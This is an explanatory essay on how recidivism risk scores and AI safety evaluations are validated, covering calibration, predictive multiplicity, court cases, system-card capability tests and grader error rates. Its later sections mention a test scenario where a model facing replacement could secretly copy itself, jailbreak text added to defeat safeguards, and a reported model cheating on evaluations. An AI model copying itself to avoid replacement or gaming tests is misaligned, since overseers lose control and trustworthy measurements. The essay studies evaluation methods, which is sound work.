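Language models can read a police report or a probation officer's notes, so they could in principle use information that a checklist leaves out. In an early test, *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) gave 17 models only ordinary survey facts about people, taken from US census data, and asked questions such as whether a person's income was above a certain level. They calculated a risk score from the probabilities each model gave to the possible answers. The scores ranked people quite well, but the probabilities were often wrong, and models trained to follow instructions tended to be overconfident.

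Those models are now old, and newer ones may well be better calibrated. But it will be difficult to test them fairly on reoffending, because ProPublica's file of Broward County defendants and their outcomes has been public for years and may be in their training data. A high score on that file could be another case of leakage.

### Why the predictions stop improving

Poor predictions can result from a bad formula, from facts missing from the file, or from events that nobody could have foreseen. Only the first of these can be fixed with a better method. The average squared error, or Brier score, can be split in the same way. Let *f* be the formula's prediction, *p* the true risk given the facts in the file, and *q* the true risk given everything that anyone could have known at the time. Then

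$$E[(Y-f)^2] = E[(f-p)^2] + E[(p-q)^2] + E[q(1-q)]$$

The terms on the right are the error due to the formula, the error due to missing facts, and the error that remains even with perfect knowledge.

In an invented example, 100 people have identical files and an average risk of 30%. A formula that gives them all 30% makes no error of the first kind, yet its Brier score is 0.21. If half of them have just lost their homes and have a risk of 50%, while the other half are settled and have a risk of 10%, recording housing would lower the score to 0.17. Even someone who knew every person's exact risk would still score 0.17, because they couldn't tell which 25 of the 50 homeless people would reoffend. Their AUC would be only 0.74.

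The choice of formula, the first term, probably isn't the main problem, because a two-item rule does about as well as COMPAS and neural networks do no better than regression. Missing facts do matter. The regression in Lin and colleagues' experiment ranked people better once it had the ten LSI-R topics, and the successful judges in Angelova and colleagues' study seem to have found something useful outside the algorithm's inputs. But nobody can measure the second and third terms separately without knowing which unrecorded facts would have helped. The Fragile Families result shows that 160 teams could not predict lives from those surveys, although the surveys were unusually detailed. The result is sometimes taken as proof that lives are unpredictable, but it doesn't establish that.

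Poorly recorded outcomes can also make behaviour look less predictable than it is. Suppose half of a group will reoffend, police catch 40% of those people more or less at random, and a perfect instrument identifies everyone who will reoffend and no one else. Of every 100 people, 20 are arrested, and the instrument flags all of them. It also flags 30 of the 80 people who are not arrested, because those 30 reoffended but were not caught. Measured against arrests, the instrument has a false positive rate of 38% and an AUC of 0.81. A researcher who saw only those figures might conclude that reoffending is hard to predict, when the difficulty was predicting whom the police would catch.

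## Using a score to decide about one person

The figures so far describe how an instrument performs across many people, but a judge must decide about one defendant. Some critics argue that group statistics are too imprecise to support a decision about an individual, however well the instrument performs overall.

### Whether group figures apply to individuals

Hart, Michie and Cooke made the best-known version of this argument in 2007. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (Imrey and Dawid, 2014) sets it out and replies to it. The main example is the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, which sorts violent offenders into nine categories. Of 618 offenders, 192 were violent again. The proportion ranged from none of the 11 people in the lowest category to all nine in the highest. The argument has four steps.

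1. The instrument gives a new offender the rate found among past offenders in the same category. In category 5, 41 of 116 people were violent again, so a new person in that category gets 35%.
2. That rate is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 27% to 44% and overlaps with the intervals of neighbouring categories, so the nine categories amount to only three distinct ones.
3. An estimate for one person is far less certain than an estimate for a group. For one person in category 5, the interval runs from 3% to 91%.
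4. A forecast that vague is no use to a court.

The third step is where the argument fails. Both intervals come from a standard formula for the uncertainty of a proportion:

$$\frac{\hat\theta + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here θ̂ is the observed rate, *n* is the number of people in the sample, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With a rate of 35% and *n* = 116, the formula gives 27% to 44%. Hart, Michie and Cooke got 3% to 91% by keeping the rate at 35% and setting *n* to 1. But a sample of one person can't have a reoffending rate of 35%, because that person either reoffended or didn't, which makes the rate 100% or 0%.

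The data contain no information about how risk varies within a category, so a better formula wouldn't justify the third step. Imrey and Dawid compare two populations. In one, everybody has a 60% chance of reoffending. In the other, 60% of people are certain to reoffend and the rest never will. If two people are picked at random from either population, there is a 36% chance that both reoffend, a 48% chance that one does and a 16% chance that neither does. Larger samples can't distinguish the populations either, as long as each person contributes only one outcome.

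Observing the same people repeatedly would distinguish the two populations. Doctors can estimate an individual patient's risk of migraine because the patient has many chances to get one. Researchers have also asked 132 mentally ill people every week about recent violence. But nobody can release the same prisoner again and again to see how often he attacks someone.

A risk of 35% for a man in category 5 means that 35% of people with scores like his were violent again. Imrey and Dawid call this an individualised risk, as opposed to an individual one. If courts insisted on a narrow interval for an individual risk, they would have to give up clinical judgement as well as risk scores, since a psychiatrist can't provide such an interval either.

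The second step is partly right. Hart, Michie and Cooke calculated an interval for each category separately, while Imrey and Dawid got theirs by fitting one logistic regression to all nine categories. Here are both sets of intervals for the middle categories.

| Category | Violent again | Rate | Separate intervals | Regression intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 of 101 | 12% | 7–20% | 9–16% |
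| 4 | 19 of 111 | 17% | 11–25% | 16–24% |
| 5 | 41 of 116 | 35% | 27–44% | 27–35% |
| 6 | 42 of 96 | 44% | 34–54% | 40–51% |
| 7 | 41 of 74 | 55% | 44–66% | 53–67% |

The regression intervals are narrower, and by the critics' test they separate five groups rather than three. But the regression assumes that risk rises by equal steps on the log-odds scale. In category 5, the observed rate is at the edge of the interval, so the assumption may not be exactly true. Collecting more data is a safer remedy. If 13,000 of 100,000 people reoffended, the interval would be 12.8% to 13.2%.

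The fourth step is wrong about usefulness, at least for policy. The top three categories contain 112 people, or 18% of the sample, including 72 of the 192 who were violent again. A probation service that concentrated on those 112 would reach 38% of the violent reoffenders without knowing anyone's individual risk, but it would also supervise 40 people who were not violent again.

An objection about fairness to those 40 remains. Imrey and Dawid accept that a society may care about more than the total amount of violence, and that a figure taken from a reference group may seem the wrong basis for deciding a particular case. This objection seems stronger against prison than against supervision, because a false positive then harms the person more. They also accept that an instrument built on data from few people can be imprecise. In a later study, Hart and Cooke fitted four variables to 90 men,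 of whom 16 had reoffended, and got wide intervals, as expected with so little data.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Imrey and Dawid also note that different instruments can classify the same person differently, with no objective reason to prefer one. *Forks Over Knives* (Greene, Shmueli and colleagues, 2020) calls this predictive inconsistency. In the Iowa case *State v. Gordon*, one tool rated a man's risk of another sexual offence as high and a second tool rated it as average. The first tool had three risk levels and the second had five, so the different labels may explain some of the disagreement.

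Part of the problem is that everyone belongs to many groups. In *United States v. Shonubi*, a court had to estimate how much heroin a Nigerian man living in America had smuggled through a New York airport on seven earlier trips. It could have used the average amount carried by all smugglers at that airport, by Nigerian smugglers at any airport, or by smugglers in general. Each average would have given a different estimate, and the estimate affected his sentence.

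Developers face similar choices. The developer of a Minnesota prison tool considered more than 100 facts about each prisoner and kept eight. A slightly different selection rule could have led to a different eight and changed some people's scores. Some machine learning methods also give different results when rerun on the same data with a new random starting point.

*Forks Over Knives* is a conceptual paper and doesn't measure how often such choices change someone's score. An invented example shows how much they could matter. Two models are tested on the same 100 people, and each makes correct predictions for 70 of them.

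| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 50 | 20 |
| Model A wrong | 20 | 10 |

The models disagree about 40 people, whose labels therefore depend on which model the agency bought. The accuracy figures don't show how often the models disagree. Two models with 70% accuracy could disagree about nobody, if they made the same 30 mistakes, or about 60 people, if they never made the same mistake. In Dressel and Farid's study, COMPAS and a crowd of untrained people were about equally accurate but disagreed about nearly a third of defendants.

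*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) examined data on reoffending and found that competing models could give "wildly conflicting predictions". Models that predict probabilities instead of labels can conflict too. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) shows that models with almost equal performance can give the same person substantially different risks, and proposes reporting the range of those risks.

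The most recent evidence is more reassuring. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) studied RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. It used records of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, with 43 facts about each person. About 39% of those released returned to prison for a new crime within five years. The researchers searched for many different points-based formulas with similar accuracy and checked how often the formulas agreed.

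They compared the result with the lowest level of agreement mathematically possible. If each model in a large set is right about 70% of people, two models picked at random will agree, on average, on at least 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of people. The Catalan models agreed substantially more often than this minimum. However, they were all sums of points based on the same 43 facts and the same past releases. Two commercial tools with different questionnaires could easily disagree more.

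Singh and Castillo recommend giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the models assigns. This stops a person from being worse off because of an arbitrary choice of model, but it can also miss more people who reoffend. Suppose half of the 40 disputed people in the example reoffend, and each model flags half of the reoffenders and half of the others. Compared with using either model alone, calling all 40 low risk would spare ten people a false flag and miss ten more reoffenders. The total number of mistakes would stay the same. An outside audit had already found that RisCanvi misses many reoffenders, so prison officials might not welcome that trade-off.

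Greene and colleagues suggest calculating each person's score under every reasonable set of design choices and showing the spread. If the spread is too wide, the court could do without a score for that person. They want domain experts to decide which choices are reasonable, and the people who will be scored to criticise those decisions. This looks practical for choices the developer controls, such as the length of the follow-up period, but it can't reveal errors in the police records that every version uses.

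### A randomised trial with a judge

An instrument might still be worth having if it helped judges make better decisions. The Wisconsin trial of the PSA tested this directly. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an early analysis of the trial, calls it the first real-world randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges, although experiments in Manhattan and Philadelphia had tested bail guidelines decades earlier.

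In Dane County, the researchers randomly selected the cases in which the judge received the PSA's scores and recommendation. The judge could require cash bail or release the person on a signature bond. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* analyses 1,891 first arrests. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts.

| | PSA not shown | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
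| Decision matched the PSA's recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge required cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge required it when the PSA recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Judge required it when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |

According to the trial's table, judges' decisions matched the recommendation 70% of the time when they had not seen it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mistakenly give this figure for judges who had seen it. Showing judges the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. It slightly changed who had to pay bail and hardly changed how many people did.

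The decisions did not become significantly more accurate for missed court dates, new offences or new violent offences. The same was true when men and women, and white and non-white defendants, were considered separately.

Selective labels made errors hard to measure, but randomisation partly solves this. Suppose that, in every 1,000 cases decided without the PSA, the judge gives signature bonds to 620 people who then appear in court. In every 1,000 decided with it, the number is 630. Because cases were assigned at random, both groups should contain the same number of people who would appear if released, so the judge must have required unnecessary bail from ten fewer people with the PSA. The researchers can calculate this difference without knowing how many people in either group would appear if released.

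The null result is weaker evidence than it looks. If the PSA only moved the judge towards its recommendation, it changed about 56 decisions in every 1,000. Even if every change had corrected a mistake, the error rate would have fallen by only 5.6 percentage points. By a rough calculation, the margin of error for missed court dates is about 6 points either way, although the researchers' adjustments for differences between cases should narrow it somewhat. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the trial reasonably powered, which seems to overstate its power. The trial is good evidence that this judge rarely changed a decision because of the PSA, but it can't distinguish a small benefit from none.

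The researchers also used interim data and ask readers to treat the results as an illustration of their method. The same judge decided both kinds of case, so the judge might have learned from the PSA in some cases and applied the lesson in others, which would make the two groups look more alike. The researchers assume this didn't happen, and used only first arrests to make the assumption more plausible.

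### What judges do with scores elsewhere

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2019 meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues, which pooled 22 observational studies of courts and agencies that adopted risk instruments. The odds ratio was 0.63 for imprisonment and 0.85 for reoffending. If 50% of people would otherwise have gone to prison, a ratio of 0.63 means that 39% did, and if 30% would otherwise have reoffended, a ratio of 0.85 means that about 27% did.

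Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call these reductions small, but a fall in imprisonment from 50% to 39% would be substantial if the instrument had caused it. The studies can't establish that it did. More than half had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the overall strength of the evidence as low. A state that buys an instrument may also be changing its sentencing laws or paying for more treatment places, and comparing the years before and after would attribute the effects of all these changes to the instrument.

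In 2003 Virginia introduced an instrument that recommended alternatives to prison for low-risk offenders. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), as reported by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found that judges often departed from its recommendations and that its influence fell over time. This is some evidence against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice too readily.

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. That was close to what the legislature wanted. The simulation assumes that imprisoned people would have behaved like released people with the same score, so it may understate the increase in reoffending if judges had good reasons for imprisoning them.

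A judge may depart from a score for reasons other than risk. In Virginia, age, marital status and employment were all associated with departures towards leniency. A 19-year-old may get a high score largely because of his age. A judge could accept that estimate of his risk and still give him a lighter sentence, thinking that youth makes him less to blame. Departures were also associated with longer sentences for black offenders, which is much harder to justify.

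Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang of why a few judges improved on an algorithm by overriding it. The researchers trained a model to predict the decisions of these judges and of the others, adding facts from the case reports that the algorithm had not used, such as homelessness and the pretrial officer's recommendation. The extra facts made only the successful judges' decisions easier to predict. This suggests that the successful judges used additional information consistently, while the others reacted to details that varied from case to case. Giving every judge more freedom to override would probably make decisions worse, since the successful judges were a small minority.

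Laboratory studies also find that people make limited use of scores. In one that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, advice made people's predictions more accurate, but they were still considerably less accurate than the algorithm's own predictions.

### Predicting an outcome and changing it

A good prediction may not lead to a good decision, and a judge who trusts an accurate risk score may still not know what to do. Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan make this one of their main objections to "predictive optimisation" in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023). They use the term for systems that predict a person's future with machine learning and base a decision about that person on the prediction. Their list of seven recurring flaws also includes poor proxies for the outcome, limits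 on how well anyone can predict people's lives, and the difficulty of contesting a decision.

A hypothetical court has 300 defendants, in three equal groups, and can pay a caseworker to phone 100 of them and drive them to their hearings.

| Group of 100 | Miss court without help | Miss court with a caseworker | Prevented by a caseworker | Prevented by jail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the court | 50 | 48 | 2 | 50 |
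| Disorganised | 30 | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Reliable | 10 | 8 | 2 | 10 |

A perfectly calibrated risk score would send the caseworker to the first group, where the help prevents two missed court dates. In the second group it would have prevented 18. What the court needs is the difference

$$E[Y(0) \mid X] - E[Y(1) \mid X]$$

where *Y*(0) is 1 if the person would miss court without help, and *Y*(1) is 1 if the person would miss it with help. The score estimates only the first term. Making it more accurate doesn't supply the second.

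The last column contains the best reply. The Pennsylvania bail data showed that jail prevents nearly every missed court date, so the second term is close to zero and the benefit is almost the same as the risk. When an action has a known and nearly complete effect, predicting the outcome is most of the problem, and better predictions allow a court to prevent more missed hearings with fewer people in jail. Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation of bail decisions relies on this.

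But the reply covers only what happens before trial. Jailed people may lose a job or a home, and some studies suggest that jail makes later offending more likely. The score doesn't account for these effects. The reply also leaves out less restrictive alternatives, which a court won't compare with jail if it looks only at risk. In the table, jailing the disorganised group prevents 30 missed court dates, but a caseworker prevents 18 of them without jailing anyone.

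Risk can also be a reasonable guide to who will benefit from help. If a programme cuts everyone's chance of reoffending by a fifth, it prevents ten offences among 100 people with a 50% risk but only two among 100 people with a 10% risk, so the highest-risk people should come first. A trial can test whether a particular programme works this way. Courts could run trials of phone calls and lifts fairly easily by choosing at random who gets them. They can't ethically send people to prison at random, so the effect of prison will remain less certain.

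Defenders can rightly add that judges without a score have the same problem, since they usually don't know how a different sentence would have affected someone. The objection is therefore a reason for an agency to find out which of its measures work before it spends money on finding the people at highest risk, rather than a reason to prefer unaided judgement. If a measure is as cheap as a text message, the agency could skip the score and use it for everybody.

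### How a court dealt with a disputed score

In *State v. Loomis*, Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges in Wisconsin, and the report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk. According to Greene and colleagues, he argued unsuccessfully that this violated his right to due process, because the formula was secret and he could not check it, and his right to an individualised sentence, because the scores described people similar to him, not him individually.

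The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that judges could consider the score along with other factors, but could not use it to decide whether someone went to prison or for how long. The court reasoned that Loomis could verify the score's accuracy by checking his questionnaire answers and the public records behind it. That would reveal a wrong number of past arrests, but not a badly chosen weight or cut-off.

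The court also required any sentencing report that included COMPAS scores to carry written warnings that the formula is secret, that the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders rather than a particular high-risk person, and that no study had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population. The report also had to warn that some studies had questioned how COMPAS classifies minority offenders, and that its makers did not develop it for sentencing.

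The warning about groups is correct, but it applies to every statistical forecast, so it doesn't help a judge decide how much weight to give this one. The warning about validation is more useful because the state could do the missing validation by following a few thousand offenders for two years. None of the warnings includes an error rate. A report could have stated that more than half of the defendants whom COMPAS rated medium or high risk in one Florida county were arrested again within two years, and that nobody had measured the equivalent rate in Wisconsin.

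The ruling also leaves the purpose of the score unclear. If the sentencing judge would have imposed the same sentence without it, as he said, its accuracy made no difference to Loomis, and the state had no need to put it in the report. If a score does sometimes change a sentence, the defendant has good reason to ask how often it is wrong, and he can't find that out by checking his own questionnaire.

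## Checking what tests of language models measure

A researcher who wants to know how often COMPAS is wrong can wait two years and count arrests. Developers of language models often worry about attacks that nobody has carried out, so they have no past cases to fit a formula to and no outcomes to count. Instead, they test for something they can observe before release and infer the risk of harm from the results.

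### One assessment from start to finish

Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report on its tests and conclusions, for each of its new Claude models. Part of the November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 is about whether the model could help someone build a new kind of biological or chemical weapon. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Nobody can count attacks with a weapon that doesn't exist yet, so Anthropic looks for a capability that would make such an attack more likely. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the company's verdict on an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, describes this capability as the ability to let a well-resourced team replace the extremely specialised experts it would otherwise need. This approach relies on the assumption that a shortage of experts holds such teams back. If the main obstacle is obtaining materials, a model could replace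 the experts without changing the danger much.

In the test, teams using the model had 16 hours to work on one of two scenarios and write a report. One scenario was about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other about rare earths (a group of metals). Neither is a weapon, so Anthropic has to assume that help with these tasks resembles help with weapons.

Graders then scored the reports, and none got more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But they estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, a model from September. Most participants (13 of 16 in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other) said they couldn't have finished in 16 hours without the model.

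The feasibility scores suggest that the plans wouldn't work, while the time estimates suggest that the model helped teams do three weeks of work in two days. The time estimates are also only opinions about how long the work would have taken without the model. Giving the same task to teams without the model would measure the difference directly.

A model crosses Anthropic's threshold if it can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers. When Anthropic changed the wording in August 2026, it concluded that its models might provide significant help but did not meet the new threshold, so they might well have met the old one. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), considers replacing experts a reasonable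 main scenario but worries about looking only at that one.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. The card describes the model as good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas are new and which technical details matter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 gives a similar reason, that the model had not improved on several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold.

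| Step | What Anthropic used | What it stands in for |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Replacing scarce experts | A higher chance of an attack |
| Test | A 16-hour exercise on bacteriophages or rare earths | Designing and making a weapon |
| Grading | Graders' scores and time estimates | Whether the plan would work, and how much the model helped |
| Threshold | "Functionally substitute" | The point at which the danger calls for more protection |
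| Verdict | Experts' overall judgement | A forecast of what people could do with the model |

Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but objects that nobody has stated what score would have reversed it, whereas anyone can look up the cut-off for the LSI-R. Without a stated cut-off, two panels could both follow the rules and still reach opposite verdicts from the same results.

A numerical estimate can be too uncertain to show whether a threshold has been crossed. When judging whether AI is speeding up its own research too much, Anthropic considers whether AI has caused a sustained doubling of the pace. According to Mowshowitz, the testing organisation METR estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times, possibly as much as 3, for a related internal model. He thinks this leaves Anthropic no basis for confidently ruling out a doubling.

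OpenAI's tests involve similar substitutions. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the company's description of EUREKA-Bench, in which a model invents methods for prediction problems in biology. OpenAI worries that scientific creativity could lead to dangerous research that is hard to anticipate, and it calls success on these harmless problems "a useful proxy". Another test has the model predict which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. The answers can't have been in the training data, which avoids one kind of leakage, but predicting an experiment's result is a very different task from building a weapon.

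### Checking that a test fits its name

Construct validity is how well a test measures the thing it is named after. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two of their criteria to AI benchmarks. The first, convergent validity, is that models that do well on one test of mathematical reasoning should also do well on others. The second, discriminant validity, is that scores for different abilities should be less closely related.

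A simple model of this treats each score as partly due to a hidden ability:

$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j\theta_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here *x* is model *i*'s score on benchmark *j*, θ is the model's level of the ability, λ is how strongly the benchmark depends on that ability, and ε is everything else that affects the score. If scores and abilities are standardised, the correlation between scores on two benchmarks is the product of their λs.

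Suppose two mathematics benchmarks correlate at 0.90 with each other, and each correlates at 0.88 with a benchmark called "honesty". If the two mathematics benchmarks depend equally on the hidden ability, λ is √0.90, or 0.95, for each of them and 0.88 ÷ 0.95, or 0.93, for the honesty benchmark. The hidden ability then explains 0.93², or 86%, of the variation in honesty scores. Honesty and measurement error together account for the other 14%, so the benchmark mostly measures how capable a model is.

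Many benchmarks come with little evidence that they measure what they are meant to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, searched 46,114 papers from leading AI conferences and had 29 experts review the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark. Only 53% of these offered any evidence of construct validity. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as definitions of words such as "harmlessness" often are. Just 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

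The choice of questions can also limit what a score means. Bean and colleagues found that 12% of the benchmarks relied entirely on easily available data, and another 27% did so in part. They give the example of questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

The review covers published benchmarks up to 2024, so it can't be used to grade the private tests in a 2026 system card. Two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

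*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists 57 ways a benchmark could mislead someone making a decision, and 196 ways to make that less likely. Its scoring system, BenchRisk, gives each failure a severity and a likelihood and multiplies them. For example, if developers can run a benchmark as often as they like, they can keep adjusting a model until it passes. BenchRisk gives this failure a severity of 0.8 and an initial likelihood of 1. Restricting access cuts the likelihood to 0.3, which reduces the risk from 0.8 to 0.24 and adds about 0.6 points to the benchmark's score. All 26 benchmarks scored in the paper had a significant weakness in at least one of five areas, such as correctness or how long the benchmark stays useful.

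Like algorithmic risk assessment tools, BenchRisk adds up points for recorded facts, but its points come from experts' opinions instead of past cases in which a benchmark misled someone. When five BenchRisk researchers scored the same benchmark separately, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 items. Its list of failures is probably more useful than its total scores.

### Answers to questions and behaviour at work

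Some safety tests work like personality questionnaires. The tester describes a situation and asks the model what it would do. In one well-known example, the tester tells the model that it is a babysitter and asks whether it would keep the child safe or expose the child to something lethal.

In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that a language model's answers to questionnaires are poor evidence of how an agent will behave. An agent is a language model inside software that lets it act, for instance by running code or sending email. The paper offers an argument and some supporting evidence, but no headline number.

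One example concerns a model that is about to be replaced. A questionnaire states this directly, mentions that the model could secretly copy itself, and asks whether it would. An agent might have to infer the same facts from an email about a software update, among messages about lunch and a fire safety policy. The agent also has no list of options, and it can take many steps, with its surroundings responding to each one. The questionnaire also relies on the model being able to report accurately what it would do.

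Critics of questionnaires accept that their case is preliminary, because a question doesn't have to resemble the behaviour it predicts. COMPAS includes a question about friends' drug use, which may be associated with reoffending even though it isn't a crime by the defendant. Psychologists justify their questionnaires by checking that people who score as extraverts also act like extraverts. Researchers could test a questionnaire for language models in the same way, by giving 30 models both the questionnaire and a realistic task, then checking whether the models with the worst answers also behaved worst. Until someone does that for a given questionnaire, its score is evidence only about the models' answers.

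### What attackers would do with the capability

Even a perfect test of a model's hacking ability leaves out most of what determines how much hacking occurs. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, start from the usual parts of a risk assessment: what could go wrong, how often it will happen and how bad it would be. A benchmark identifies something that could go wrong and gives some evidence of how often it will happen. It doesn't measure whether attackers would find the model cheaper or easier to use than their existing methods, or how much damage their attacks would do.

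The main example is phishing, in which criminals send fake emails to steal money or passwords. Studies had shown that language models write convincing phishing emails, yet the FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. Another count of phishing fell suddenly when a free service for registering web addresses closed, which suggests that writing the emails was never the hard part. Some scammers may even want unconvincing emails, because only the most gullible people reply to them. A test of how fluently a model writes would then measure the wrong skill for assessing the risk of phishing.

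Lukošiūtė and Swanda also tested models on 100 realistic questions an attacker might ask. The models usually complied but were only moderately accurate, and the researchers judged the overall risk from this kind of help to be moderate. However, none of the questions covers breaking into a system in the first place or moving from one machine to another.

The evidence on attacks has changed since early 2025, and Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that criminals and groups linked to governments use AI in real cyberattacks. This weakens the suggestion that attackers aren't interested, but not the argument that a test score can't measure their interest. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) shows that companies still define cyber risk largely by capability. A model reaches the company's highest level, Critical, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without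 human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal. Neither condition covers how many people would use the model for such attacks.

### Deciding which answers are harmful

Red-teaming studies usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced a harmful answer. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 of these papers. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Many of the others took a definition from earlier work or relied on the software that marked the answers to classify them as harmful or not.

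To see how much this matters, the researchers put 520 harmful requests to each of two older Meta models, adding text designed to defeat the models' safeguards. Eight automated graders marked the same 1,040 answers. One researcher also marked them by hand and found 48 harmful. This table compares four of the graders with the researcher's marks. The last column is calculated from the published counts.

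| Grader | Harmful answers caught (of 48) | Other answers flagged (of 992) | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 41 | 27 | 60% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 20 | 69% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 82% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 | 45 | 22% |

The HarmBench classifier gave the older model a higher attack success rate than the newer one (4.4% against 1.9%), but OpenAI Moderation gave it a lower rate (3.5% against 7.7%). The researcher found little difference when grading by hand. Someone using only one of the automated graders could therefore have concluded that either model was safer, depending on which grader they chose.

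Some disagreements between graders come from plain mistakes, as when OpenAI Moderation flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. Others come from different ideas of harm. When one model answered a request for fake news with a story about pirates demanding someone's underwear, two graders flagged it as violent and two treated it as parody. The success rate also depends on the cut-off. One grader rated answers from 1 to 5, and counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

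One person made the hand marks, so they aren't definitive either. But there is no neutral way to decide whether a borderline case counts as harm, and if a study doesn't state its definition, readers have to guess it.

The same answer can also be safe for one person and dangerous for another. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) used an automated grader to rate models' advice on health and money from 1 to 7. For highly vulnerable people, such as someone with both heavy debts and a chronic illness, the advice scored 5 ("safe") when the grader had no information about the person and 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when it had a description of them. The researchers didn't formally check the grader against human experts, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size.

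Anthropic has accepted much of this criticism. In a November 2026 post, the company recommended checking automated graders against human experts and warned against counting refusals, according to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on a refusal test without directing anyone to help.

### Grading rare failures

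Grader errors matter most when harmful answers are rare. Suppose a model gives 1 harmful answer in every 100,000, and a developer checks 10 million answers with a grader that catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged | 90 | 99,999 |

Of the 100,089 flags, 90 are correct, or about 1 in 1,100. This proportion is the positive predictive value from the discussion of risk scores, here at a very low base rate. About 69% of Llama Guard 3's flags were correct in the experiment above because 4.6% of the answers were harmful. With the same error rates and 1 harmful answer in 100,000, about 1 flag in 2,150 would be correct.

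The flags also give a bad estimate of how often the model fails. The grader flags about 1% of all answers, which is a thousand times the true rate. A developer who knows the grader's error rates can correct for this:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{share flagged} - \text{false flag rate}}{\text{share of harmful answers caught} - \text{false flag rate}}$$

With the exact figures, the formula correctly gives 1 in 100,000. But if the developer puts the false flag rate at 0.99% when it is really 1%, the formula gives 12 in 100,000, and if the developer puts it at 1.01%, the result is negative. To measure a failure this rare, the developer would have to know the grader's false flag rate far more precisely than it could be estimated from a few thousand hand-marked answers.

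The grader can still help find examples of harmful answers. One person reading the 100,089 flagged answers at one a minute would find 90 of the 100 harmful ones in about ten months, which a large company can afford. A second grader could reduce the number of answers to read. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 1 in 13 of the answers that both graders flagged would be harmful. In practice their mistakes would probably overlap, since both could wrongly flag a refusal that mentions a bomb.

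### One model, three time horizons

Scoring rules can decide the result even when nobody disputes what harm is. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR fits a curve of the same logistic form as a risk instrument:

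$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b(\log h - \log t)$$

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *b* is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the right side is zero and *p* is 50%.

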